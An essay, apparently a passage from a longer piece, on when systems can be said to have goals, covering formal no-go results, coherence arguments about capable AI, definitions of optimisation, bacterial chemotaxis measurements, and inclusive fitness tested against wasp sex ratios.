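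Real *E. coli* tumbles partly at random, so the theorem does not establish a unique goal of this kind for it. Every system is optimal for some teleo-environment, possibly a trivial one, but a random policy can never be the only optimal one. Suppose a random policy consists of following one of two deterministic policies, chosen by a coin toss. Its probability of success is the average of the two deterministic policies' probabilities. If that average is as high as possible, each of the two probabilities must be equally high, so both deterministic policies are also optimal.

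This changes if we compare the system only with others that have the same limitations. Decision theorists study an absent-minded driver who cannot remember which junctions he has passed. In a simple version, he gets home only by going straight on at the first junction and turning at the second, and the two look the same to him. If he always goes straight on or always turns, he fails. If he turns with probability p, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. Among drivers with no memory, the only optimal policy is therefore random. A bacterium with a few seconds of memory may also do best by acting partly at random.

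Requiring the beliefs that go with a goal to change sensibly as new inputs arrive is not enough to exclude contrived goals. McGregor and colleagues show that an optimal system can always meet this requirement if nothing limits its memory. After each step, the system is still optimal for an updated version of the old teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must also reason as if it has not yet succeeded.

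In their example, the first step succeeds with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, the system ends up in world X, and otherwise it ends up in world Y. The system cannot tell which world it is in. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. The system should choose B even though it is probably in X, because in X it has already succeeded. This reasoning is sensible when the goal is a single success, but it applies just as well to a contrived goal.

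Every deterministic system is optimal for some goal, so being optimal for some goal cannot distinguish agents from other systems. McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". They doubt that it would often be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying the agent believes it must act exactly as it does. Their framework does not yet have a way to rank such explanations, though they suspect that limits on a system's reasoning may provide one.

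### Do coherent AI systems have to pursue goals?

Shah used the trivial utility function to criticise an argument about highly capable AI. The argument begins with an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. If it prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, someone can charge it a penny for each exchange until it has its original fruit back and three pennies fewer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended the requirement of consistency to gambles, proving that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it maximised expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

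According to this argument, we should not expect to notice such mistakes in an AI system much smarter than us, because it would have noticed them first. It will therefore look to us as if it maximises expected utility. Many people consider systems that do this dangerous, because a system that competently pursues a slightly wrong goal could do great harm.

Shah accepts that we could model the system in this way, but denies that this shows it will pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Every policy maximises some utility function, even a policy of random twitching, which does not look dangerous. The axioms don't show that the system will pursue goals either. Most of them concern gambles, and in a world without chance they require only that the agent's preferences contain no cycles. An observer who sees the agent bring about one history can always satisfy this requirement by ranking that history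 first.

Even a series of exchanges that seems to lead back to its start may be harmless. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back at the start with less money, but has had the holiday they wanted. If preferences can be about whole histories, any sequence of exchanges can likewise be one that the agent wanted.

Shah argued only that we cannot infer from a system's intelligence alone that it pursues goals. He treated it as a separate claim that people are especially likely to build systems that pursue goals.

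Grace replies that the argument should be about probabilities, because consistency can make some behaviours more likely than others even if it never makes any impossible. She also argues that an agent can look consistent from the outside without being consistent. In her example, an assistant offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays more than the original price and can't attend the morning classes.

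An observer can explain this away by supposing that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals, or enjoyed talking to the gym's sales bot. But suppose the mechanism that produces its choices actually favours better memberships and more money for its user, and weighs the two differently in each comparison. Then the assistant has a reason to change, whatever the observer supposes. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and competition may favour assistants that waste less.

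Grace expects an agent that becomes more consistent to keep roughly the same preferences, with fewer conflicts between them. For example, if an agent sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of exchanges. She therefore thinks that greater consistency will usually make an agent pursue goals more forcefully.

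This is a plausible answer to the claim that consistency makes no difference to what we should expect, but it doesn't establish how much difference it makes. Grace presents her account of how agents would change as a set of hypotheses, and notes that humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The argument may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

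Her reply also depends on knowing what the assistant prefers without inferring it from the sequence of deals. If "what it prefers" means whatever would make its choices optimal, it can have no conflict to resolve. Grace illustrates the difference with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect only the second to drive off, once the couple agrees. To predict this, we need information about the couples that we can't get from seeing that the cars are parked.

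### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) draw a broader conclusion from results like Ng and Russell's. They describe an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice by the observer, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

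Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We might count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether a policy is adaptive also depends on a choice. If it gives different outputs for different inputs, it is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if we regard it as one fixed rule. Their example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C. We can say that its goal is to set the room to 20°C, just as we can say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simpler explanations, and Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary.

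Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. They make a good case that the observer has to choose something, but it is less clear that the choice has to be arbitrary. They themselves suggest, following Dennett, that we could select frames by how well the frames predict or explain, and some frames will do better than others by that standard.

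An answer can also depend on a frame of reference without being up to the observer. A passenger walking along a train moves at one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, but once we choose to measure relative to the track, we can be wrong about the speed. Similarly, an observer may choose to test whether a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C and then find that it doesn't. The observer can decide the result only by changing the target after seeing the temperature.

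### What the theorem defeats

The theorem is about finding a goal for a given behaviour, so it doesn't imply that a given goal will fit every behaviour. A utility function that rates all histories equally does fit every behaviour, but any other utility function rates some histories above others, and a system can end up with one of the lower-rated ones.

A goal copied from past behaviour always fits that behaviour but predicts nothing new. Suppose an observer watches a bacterium take ten steps, each a run or a tumble, and says that its goal was to take exactly those steps. This goal gives no reason to expect a run rather than a tumble at the eleventh step, because the observer could extend it either way and it would still fit the first ten.

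The theorist in McGregor and colleagues' framework can do better, because a goal copied from the entire policy gives a prediction for every situation. But the theorist must know the policy first, and the goal only repeats it. For example, a deterministic system might choose between two actions at each of ten steps and receive one of two inputs after each step. It has one possible situation at the first step, before any input, two at the second, four at the third, and so on up to 512 at the tenth, for a total of 1,023. To specify the copied goal, the theorist has to state the system's action in each one, which is the same as writing out the policy.

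The theorem therefore rules out attributing goals retrospectively, at least where nothing limits the choice of goal. It also rules out identifying agents merely by the fact that their behaviour is optimal for something. It does not rule out attributing a goal that someone specified independently and that the behaviour might have failed to serve.

Success in such a test doesn't show that the goal is the only one that fits. If a bacterium reaches the aspartate as predicted, a goal defined afterwards as making those exact movements will fit at least as well. But the prediction could have failed, so its success is a good reason to rely on the chemical goal for the next prediction. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the system. To learn that, we may need to examine the mechanism, as Grace's example of the assistant suggests.

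Specifying a goal independently of a system's behaviour does not rule out every trivial goal. Before seeing a system, anyone can write down a reward that is zero for every outcome, and the system will maximise it whatever it does. A target can also be specified independently but be too easy to reach, like the hole at the bottom of a pinball table, where the ball ends up whatever path it takes.

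## Ruling out targets that are too easy to hit

We can predict that a rock will still be a rock tomorrow, that a ball rolling around a bowl will settle at the bottom, and that a capped bottle will keep its water. We can name these outcomes without watching the objects and predict them without working out what happens in between, but few people would say that the rock has the goal of staying a rock.

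The improbability condition should exclude these cases, but whether it does depends on the baseline. Nearly all possible arrangements of a rock's atoms are clouds of gas, so the rock's survival looks very improbable if the baseline is all possible arrangements. Its survival scores almost zero bits if the baseline is what happens to rocks that nothing directs.

A natural baseline is the same situation without the system. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, by the AI researcher Daniel Filan, discusses definitions on which a system optimises for an outcome if there is more of it than there would be if the system did not exist or had been randomly scrambled. Filan had earlier argued against such definitions using the bottle cap and his own liver. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill, so the cap makes a large difference, but it is only a rigid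 object that somebody designed to keep the water in. If his liver stopped working, he could not earn money, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be without a liver. It would be odd to conclude that the liver is working towards a high bank balance.

Filan later realised that the comparison can also miss real optimisers. He borrowed the idea from thought experiments by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a typical one, Alice decides to kill Bob, unaware that someone would have made her do it if she had decided not to. She seems responsible, although she could not have done otherwise. Similarly, suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, and a backup would take over if it failed. Removing the thermostat would not change the temperature, even though the thermostat is controlling it.

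### The length of a goal

One proposal gives simple goals more weight than complicated ones. We measure the length in bits of each goal's shortest description in a fixed language, such as a programming language. Each extra bit halves the goal's weight, so a goal that needs ten more bits gets about a thousandth of the weight. This also extends the correction for the number of candidates to an unlimited list of goals, because we can subtract the goal's length instead of log₂(N).

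The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a formal measure along these lines, which she calls goal-directed intelligence. A policy has at least g bits of it if there is a utility function, together with a set of expectations about the world, such that every policy that does at least as well satisfies

length of that policy ≥ length of the utility function + cost of the expectations + g.

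Expectations incur a penalty for departing from a standard starting point that favours simple worlds. This penalty discourages contrived beliefs, such as the belief that one wrong move would rule out success for ever.

The system's own policy does as well as itself, so the inequality must hold for that policy too, and g cannot exceed the length of the policy minus the length of the utility function. A rock's policy is to do nothing whatever happens, which takes very few bits to write down, so g for a rock is close to zero at best. g is also close to zero at best for a goal copied from a policy, because the copy is about as long as the policy.

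Kosoy's measure also gives bacteria a low score. Berg's rule for tumbling can be written in one line, so a cell that follows it scores close to zero even if it climbs every aspartate gradient. This may be reasonable for a measure of intelligence, but a system can reach a target reliably with a short policy.

*Consequentialists*, an essay on what makes something an agent, uses a less formal test, which counts a system as an agent to the extent that simple utility functions predict what it does. This test excludes contrived goals but not easy ones. The essay claims that no simple utility function predicts a rock well, and that if a rock values anything, it is something as odd as "the steps in the dance of being an ordinary rock". That phrase fairly describes the trivial utility function, but "stay a rock" is much shorter and correctly predicts that the rock will be there tomorrow. "Ball at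 the bottom" and "water in the bottle" are short too.

Another test in the essay, which checks whether a system responds to opportunities, works better for the rock. Almost any agent could use a hundred-dollar bill, but a rock with one placed on it gets no closer to any goal, and it does nothing when someone takes the bill away. A bacterium would ignore the bill too, so the bait has to suit the candidate goal. For *E. coli*, it might be aspartate. The test has little to do with the length of the system's goal.

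Another objection to weighting by length is that length depends on the language. In a language with a single symbol for the movements of one filmed bacterium, the track goal is about as short as a goal can be. A standard theorem limits this effect for general-purpose programming languages. We can translate a description from one to another by adding an interpreter, so changing languages never lengthens it by more than the interpreter's length. But this limit doesn't help if the interpreter takes 1,000 bits and the goals we are comparing take about 50.

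*Consequentialists* replies that theories of induction have the same problem and remain useful. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, gives more weight to hypotheses that are shorter as computer programs, so someone has to choose the programming language. If the language is strange enough, the method will predict that Canada is about to invade the United States. In a dialogue quoted in the essay, one speaker answers that no method can stop people from making such mistakes, but a good method makes them obvious, because anyone who makes one has to defend an enormously complicated language.

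The comparison with induction helps only up to a point. Someone who starts with a poor language for induction keeps receiving data, and enough data will outweigh almost any choice of language. An observer with one short film of a bacterium cannot count on having enough data, and so needs to choose the language before seeing the film, for the same reason that the target has to be chosen beforehand.

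### Systems that return to their target

Alex Flint, another AI alignment researcher, defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The system includes everything involved, so when a team builds a house, the system is the team, the materials and the site. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day.

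Flint also gives the example of a program that calculates the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to make (x² − 2)² smaller. At each step, the program subtracts a fraction of the slope, 4x(x² − 2), from x. If the fraction is 0.05 and the first estimate is 1, the next three are 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393, and later ones approach 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 1.8 halfway through, the program still ends at 1.414. If they change it to −1, the program ends at −1.414, the other number whose square is 2, so it recovers only from some disturbances.

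Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap and the rock. The water molecules in a capped bottle stay inside, but a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. A rock likewise stays in one piece, but does not put itself back together after a hammer breaks it.

The definition does not exclude the ball, because it rolls to the bottom wherever in the bowl we push it. Flint accepts this, but considers it a weak form of optimisation because the ball reaches the bottom despite only a few kinds of disturbance. A cube put in its place would not roll down. A robot assigned to get the ball to the bottom could also lift it over a barrier, so the ball and robot together would be a more robust system. *Defining optimization*, which lists difficult cases for such definitions, similarly accepts that any system with an attractor, a set of states into which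 it settles, is an optimiser, and uses the word "agent" for the more interesting ones.

Requiring the target to be smaller than the basin also excludes some systems that clearly have goals. One reader of Flint's work imagined a highly capable AI system that wants to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, but stops caring once anything disturbs the position. The system would stop a hand that reached for a piece, but it would never restore the position, so its target is the same as its basin, as with the bottle cap. A fair test should therefore include disturbances that threaten to move the system out of the target as well as ones that already have.

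Another reader objected that an observer can make any system's basin as large as they like by adding dummy dimensions to its description that reset to zero after every step. For example, adding twenty on-off switches that reset themselves multiplies the number of starting configurations by 2²⁰, or about a million, but adds no target configurations. The reader suggested using the simplest description of the system, but doubted that this would remove the dependence on the observer's assumptions.

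Flint's requirement that configurations be physical is only a partial answer. It rules out imaginary switches, but someone could build real ones and attach them to a rock. A better answer is that the switches are irrelevant to the target. If the candidate goal is for the rock to stay whole, flipping a switch does not threaten it. The observer should name the disturbances in advance, along with the target, and choose ones that could keep an undirected system from reaching that target.

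### Persistence and plasticity in bacteria and a person

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned the idea of recovery into two measurements, which they tried out at Duke University. Persistence is how much more often a system moves towards the goal than chance would predict. Suppose that it makes N moves, G of which take it closer to the goal, and that a randomly moving system would get closer with a fraction R of its moves. Then

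persistence = (G/N − R) ÷ (1 − R).

A system that always moves closer to the target scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. R is 0.5 for movement along an open line, but walls and rules of movement can change it.

Plasticity measures how little the path to the goal lengthens when a system starts farther away. To calculate it, Lee and McShea plot path length against starting distance, fit a straight line and divide 1 by its slope. A system that always goes straight to the goal scores 1. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds two centimetres to the path, the system scores 0.5.

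Lee and McShea applied both measures to other researchers' recordings of *E. coli* in a channel with a steady gradient of methylaspartate, an attractant that the cells cannot metabolise. The recordings therefore concern the chemical goal, not the gene goal. They noted each cell's position along the channel every half second and divided the channel into bands. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) went up the gradient, giving a persistence of 0.045. The nine bands that cover most of the channel all scored between about 0.03 and 0.05. The bands at the two ends scored about 0 and 0.16, probably because the researchers lost some tracks near the edges.

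A bias of 52 to 48 is small, but it appears throughout the middle of the channel. It would be hard to detect in a single cell. Even if each move were independent of the last, an observer would need about 2,000 moves, or roughly 15 minutes of film, before the bias was two standard errors from chance.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel and measured the paths of cells that reached it. Path length increased by 1.40 units for each extra unit of starting distance from the line, so plasticity was 0.71. With a goal line at a higher concentration, it was 0.50. Lee and McShea could use only cells that reached the line while the camera was following them. They see no reason why this should distort the slope, but even a cell that ignored the attractant might look fairly direct if we counted only the times it reached the line quickly. Measuring cells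 that cannot sense the attractant would show how much of the score comes from this selection.

The other subject was a person who moved a finger along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid on a metal plate to find a hidden source of heat. Over 40 runs, the person first felt the heat about 10 centimetres away on average. Just inside that distance, 85 of 120 moves (71%) brought the finger closer, compared with the 44% expected by chance. Persistence there was therefore 0.48. Persistence was generally lower further away, falling to about 0.09 in one band. Plasticity was only 0.18, probably because the person had to search for a while before feeling anything.

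So the person was more persistent than the bacteria but less plastic. Lee and McShea warn against treating this as a comparison of the two species, because the tasks were so different. They set no minimum score for a system to count as goal-directed. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

A ball in a bowl of syrup would score 1, the maximum, for both persistence and plasticity, because every move takes it closer to the bottom by the most direct path. Lee and McShea intend these measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, so the example doesn't contradict them. But it means we can't use high scores to find out which systems are goal-directed.

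The ball's persistence depends on what we include in its surroundings. If we include gravity and the shape of the bowl, every move an undirected object made would also be towards the bottom, so R is 1 and the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. No such force pushes a passive bacterium up a chemical gradient, so R stays at 0.5 and the cell's small bias counts as persistence.

Philosophers had already tried to exclude the ball by looking at how things work inside. Lee and McShea recount that Nagel excluded it because it has no internal mechanism with several parts that respond to each other, and Mayr because natural laws alone bring it to the bottom, without an internal program.

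We can turn Nagel's reason into a baseline by imagining the same object in the same place, but with its parts jammed so that they cannot respond to each other or to the surroundings. A bacterium with jammed motors drifts at random, and a jammed thermostat lets the room get cold. A ball has no moving parts to jam, so it is its own baseline and scores 0 bits for reaching the bottom. The rock and the bottle cap score 0 for the same reason. Filan's example worked because removing the cap lets the water out, but a jammed cap still keeps the water in.

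### Does a goal predict better than a rule?

Another approach is to ask whether a goal predicts the behaviour better than an explanation without one. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs, and an agent by what it optimises. The observer starts with a probability of a half for each type of description, works out how probable the system's actions are on each, and applies Bayes' rule:

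P(agent given the actions) = P(actions if agent) ÷ [P(actions if agent) + P(actions if device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices, so a type of description that could have fitted almost anything gets little credit for fitting what happened.

Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room if it is too cold" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the opposite extreme from the stone. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but its goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to state.

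Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, which allows 4²⁴ different rules. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route. Both descriptions allow for mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A system doesn't have to be efficient to count as an agent. When the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away, the odds were nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent.

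Orseau and colleagues' calculation classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. The only goals on their list were the four balloons, so the calculation did not compare the turning rule with a goal of avoiding walls, though they admit it is tempting to say that the triangle wants to avoid them.

After 100 random moves, the probability of a device was 92%, although both the device and agent descriptions predicted the moves worse than pure chance. Giving each of the four possible moves a probability of 1/4 makes the probability of the whole sequence about e^(−138.6), compared with e^(−141.6) under the device description and e^(−144.1) under the agent description. An observer who compares only two explanations may become confident in a bad one, so the candidates should include pure chance.

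The result can also depend on whether the goal is allowed to change. In one run, the triangle first moved as if towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description did much worse than the device description if the triangle had to keep the same goal throughout, but much better if it could switch. Orseau and colleagues treat switches as improbable, so an agent description does less well if it needs many of them. But an observer who allows switching only after seeing the triangle change course is again attributing the goal retrospectively.

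Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative because the answer depends on the observer's prior. The prior matters a great deal if devices include all computer programs, weighted by length. Some of these programs contain an interpreter that takes a goal and works out the best actions. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the interpreter to the description, so even endless goal-seeking behaviour cannot raise the odds in favour of an agent beyond a fixed limit. Penalising slow programs greatly weakens this limit, but may make everything look like an agent, because the agent description is not penalised for the time its planning takes. They suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals. This may work, but it is hard to say why the penalty should be exactly double.

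### What a goal needs and what an agent needs

The baseline with jammed parts and the test of recovery exclude different cases:

| System and candidate goal | Does jamming its parts prevent the outcome? | Does it restore the outcome after a disturbance? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock: stay whole | No | No |
| Ball: reach the bottom of the bowl | No | Yes |
| Bottle cap: keep the water in | No | No |
| Liver: keep its owner's bank balance high | Yes | No |
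| Clock: show the right time | Yes | No |
| Thermostat: keep the room at 20°C | Yes | Yes |
| *E. coli*: reach more aspartate | Yes | Yes |

The criterion needs both tests, and only the thermostat and the bacterium pass both. A liver keeps its owner fit to earn money, but it doesn't respond if someone empties their bank account. A clock shows the right time only while its parts move, but if someone turns its hands back ten minutes, it stays ten minutes slow.

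A river would also pass the test, which is harder to accept. Suppose the candidate goal is for its water to reach the sea. If the river freezes solid, the water stays where it is, and if someone dams it, the water rises until it spills over. Another explanation is that water flows downhill. The River Jordan can decide between the two, because it ends in the Dead Sea, a lake more than 400 metres below sea level, which only the downhill explanation predicts.

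Someone could change the river's goal to reaching lower ground, but this only repeats what the rival explanation already predicts. We could accept it as a goal attribution that tells us nothing new. If we reject it because a river is not an agent, we are relying on an intuition about the word "agent" rather than on anything the river does.

The criterion therefore requires comparing the goal with its rivals where they predict different outcomes, but the goal doesn't have to be the best description overall. AlphaGo would still be playing to win even if someone could calculate all its moves from its numbers, as they could in principle calculate Kasparov's chances.

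Requiring a goal to be simple is a safeguard for goals that someone chose after seeing the behaviour. A goal specified independently of the behaviour can be as complicated as we like. For example, a delivery robot may have a list of 10,000 addresses in no particular order. The list takes a long time to describe, but anyone who has it can say where each parcel should go before the robot sets off.

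*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a stricter idea of agency from a 2023 paper by Kenton and colleagues, in which agents are systems that would adapt their policy if they knew that their decisions affected the world differently. If someone swapped the controls of a heater and an air conditioner, a person in a cold room would soon learn to press the other button, but an ordinary thermostat would keep cooling the room. In the 1974 experiment, *E. coli* also kept making longer runs when they brought it no more glutamate than short ones. Neither the thermostat nor the bacterium seems to be an agent in this sense, but in their usual surroundings we can still predict the room's temperature from the setting on the dial and where the bacterium will end up from the direction of the gradient.

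## Inclusive fitness as the goal of organisms

Nobody gives a wasp or a bacterium a goal the way someone gives a delivery robot a list of addresses, so a biologist who wants to identify the organism's goal without relying on its behaviour needs another source. Biologists usually turn to the theory of natural selection, and the goal they usually take from it is inclusive fitness.

Inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own offspring. It therefore covers cases like worker honeybees, which feed their mother's young and usually have none of their own. Having as many offspring as possible is a more obvious candidate for an organism's goal, but it doesn't fit these bees.

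### What counts towards inclusive fitness

Hamilton's calculation starts with the number of offspring an organism has. He removes the effects of its neighbours, so offspring that it owes to their help no longer count. He then adds the organism's effect on each neighbour's number of offspring, multiplied by r, its relatedness to that neighbour. The value of r is 1 for a clone, 1/2 for a full sibling, 1/4 for a half-sibling and 1/8 for a cousin.

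Rubin, in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, gives the example of an animal that has three offspring, one of them only because a neighbour helped. The animal has also helped the neighbour have one extra offspring. If the animal and its neighbour are full sisters, the animal's inclusive fitness is 3 − 1 + ½ × 1 = 2.5. Without the subtraction, the offspring owed to the neighbour's help would count in full towards its mother's inclusive fitness and again towards the neighbour's.

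Hamilton also derived a condition for when a gene for a social behaviour will spread. If the behaviour costs the actor c offspring and brings the recipient b offspring, the gene spreads when

rb > c.

Suppose that helping leaves the helper with one fewer offspring (c = 1) and the recipient with two more (b = 2). Between clones, rb is 2, so the gene spreads. Between cousins, rb is 1/4, so it does not. Between full siblings, rb equals c, so selection neither favours nor opposes the gene. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane is said to have joked that he would lay down his life for "two brothers or eight cousins" (Birch and Okasha 2015, *Kin Selection and Its Critics*). In either case, rb would again equal c. Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it has a cost to the actor and benefits another organism, whatever the actor's motive and even if it has none.

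Relatedness does not have to come from a family tree. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, define it for organisms that meet in pairs as

r = P(partner helps, given that the actor helps) − P(partner helps, given that the actor does not).

If 60% of helpers have a partner that helps, but only 10% of non-helpers do, r is 0.5. Helping can spread in such a population because its benefits go mostly to other helpers.

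### From selection to a goal

Inclusive fitness seems to be a good example of a consequence specified in advance. A biologist who knows how each possible behaviour would affect the reproduction of an animal and its relatives, and how closely they are related, can work out which behaviour would give the highest inclusive fitness before observing the animal.

However, Hamilton's rule is about which genes spread, and a goal attribution is about an organism. Grafen set out to connect them. On the genetic side he used the Price equation, which relates the change in a gene's frequency to reproductive success. If the gene has no unfair advantage in getting into offspring, the equation is

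w̄ × (change in the gene's frequency) = cov(w, g),

where w is an individual's number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and g records whether the individual carries the gene. The covariance, cov(w, g), is positive if carriers have more offspring than average. Grafen rearranged the equation so that each effect on reproduction counts for the individual that caused it instead of the one that received it. Weighted by relatedness, these effects add up to the change in inclusive fitness.

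The other side is an imaginary decision-maker who has correct prior probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest average inclusive fitness. Grafen then proved links between the two sides, chiefly that if no feasible mutation can spread, every individual acts as this decision-maker would.

The proof assumes that the effects of different individuals on one individual's fitness add up (additivity), and that the size of an effect depends only on the actor and not, for example, on how well the recipient can use the help. It also assumes that fitness does not depend on how common a behaviour is, and that all individuals face the same set of problems. Grafen admits that additivity is not generally realistic. A queen ant that can reproduce only if several groups of specialised workers do their jobs at once is a clear exception, because no group's contribution has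 a fixed size. Birch and Okasha add that the result does not show that selection will lead to such a state, since gene frequencies may cycle for ever.

Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, object that the quantity in Grafen's model does not depend on what other individuals do, so on their reading the model does not cover social interaction in any broad sense. Their own model has groups containing different classes, such as queens and workers. In it, inclusive fitness is generally a property of all the carriers of a gene in a class taken together, and it depends on events in earlier generations that no living individual controls. Those events hardly matter if selection is weak, meaning that the competing behaviours differ only slightly in their effects on fitness. Each individual then appears to maximise its own inclusive fitness, provided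 that all the others do too. This result is a first-order approximation, so it is not guaranteed to hold when the differences in fitness are large.

### A prediction about wasps

The best-known numerical prediction of this kind concerns the proportion of sons that a mother should have. In 1967 Hamilton considered species in which a few mothers lay their eggs in one place, the offspring mate there, and the mated daughters then leave. If there is only one mother, her sons compete with each other to mate with their sisters, so most of them are a waste. With n unrelated mothers contributing equally, Hamilton calculated that the proportion of sons should be

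(n − 1) ÷ 2n.

Suppose two mothers lay 100 eggs each, and the second has 25 sons and 75 daughters. We can score the first mother by counting her daughters and adding the number of daughters, from either family, that her sons mate with. If she also has 25 sons, she has 75 daughters and her sons get half of the 150 matings, for a total of 150. If she has 50 sons, she has 50 daughters and her sons get two thirds of the 125 matings, for a total of about 133. If she has only 10 sons, the total is about 137. The best number of sons is 25, as the formula predicts.

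Having 25 sons is best for our mother only because the other mother also has 25. If the other mother had 50, ours would do best with about 21. Grafen's theorem therefore does not cover the most famous prediction from inclusive fitness, because the theorem does not allow fitness to depend on what others commonly do. The prediction is closer to Lehmann and Rousset's result, in which each individual does the best it can given that the others do too.

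Fig wasps seem ideal for a test. The mothers lay their eggs inside a fig and die there, so researchers can count them, and the offspring mate before the daughters leave. Like other wasps, they are haplodiploid, which means that fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males. Inbreeding then makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, so she should have slightly fewer sons than the formula gives. If every fig has the same number of mothers, the correction is to multiply by (4n − 2) ÷ (4n − 1). *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical observed values:

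| Mothers in the fig | Sons predicted, diploid | Sons predicted, haplodiploid | Sons typically observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | about 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | about 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 35% | about 40% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% | levels off around 50% |

The prediction of zero for a single mother is not meant literally, because her daughters need someone to mate with. Otherwise the agreement looks impressive, although the formula for the wrong genetic system fits slightly better than the formula for the right one.

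Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, think claims that the wasps' sex ratios closely fit theory are exaggerated. The theory is about what each mother does, but many studies report only averages, which could match the prediction even if no mother followed the predicted strategy. Across 39 species, the clutches of single mothers averaged 182 eggs and 12% sons. Existing models cannot explain this many sons by the need to fertilise the daughters, and Greeff and Kjellberg conclude that the models make no testable prediction for single mothers.

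There is also evidence that the wasps adjust their sex ratios by a simple mechanism that doesn't require counting the other mothers. They lay most of their male eggs early, and they lay fewer eggs in total when the fig is crowded. For example, a wasp that always laid 20 sons before any daughters would have 10% sons if she were alone and laid 200 eggs, 25% if crowding limited her to 80 eggs, and 40% if it limited her to 50.

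Such a mechanism is compatible with the goal, just as Berg's tumbling rule is compatible with the chemical goal. But it makes the rise in the proportion of sons weaker evidence that selection has finely adjusted that proportion, because a wasp that laid her sons first for some other reason would show the same rise. Greeff and Kjellberg's calculations suggest that selection would favor having few sons much more strongly than having exactly the right number. In a population where every mother has 50% sons, a lone mother with 10% sons would have 80% higher fitness. In one of their examples, with two mothers and clutches of 210 eggs, the best number of sons is 45, but any number from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9% of the maximum fitness.

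A test with another wasp, *Goniozus nephantidis*, also varied whether the mothers were sisters. Sisters should have fewer sons, since each sister's sons compete with her nephews. Gardner and Hardy (2020), in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*, derived the size of this effect from inclusive fitness and compared it with data from 123 broods. Without inbreeding, the proportion of sons in a group of sisters should be a quarter of that in an equally large group of unrelated mothers. The broods of sisters were about 10% male, and those of unrelated mothers about 40%.

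The predicted direction was correct, but individual broods varied so much that the model explained only about 9% of the variation. Hamilton's haplodiploid formula, which ignores whether the mothers are sisters, did worse than predicting the average proportion for every brood. Gardner and Hardy's model also has an adjustable parameter, the average level of inbreeding. They set it to zero because that fitted the broods best, but acknowledged that zero is probably unrealistic for a species in which a single mother usually founds a brood and brothers mate with sisters. With inbreeding set above 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, their model also did worse than predicting the average. Someone who had estimated inbreeding from the wasps' way of life before looking at the broods might well have made a prediction that failed.

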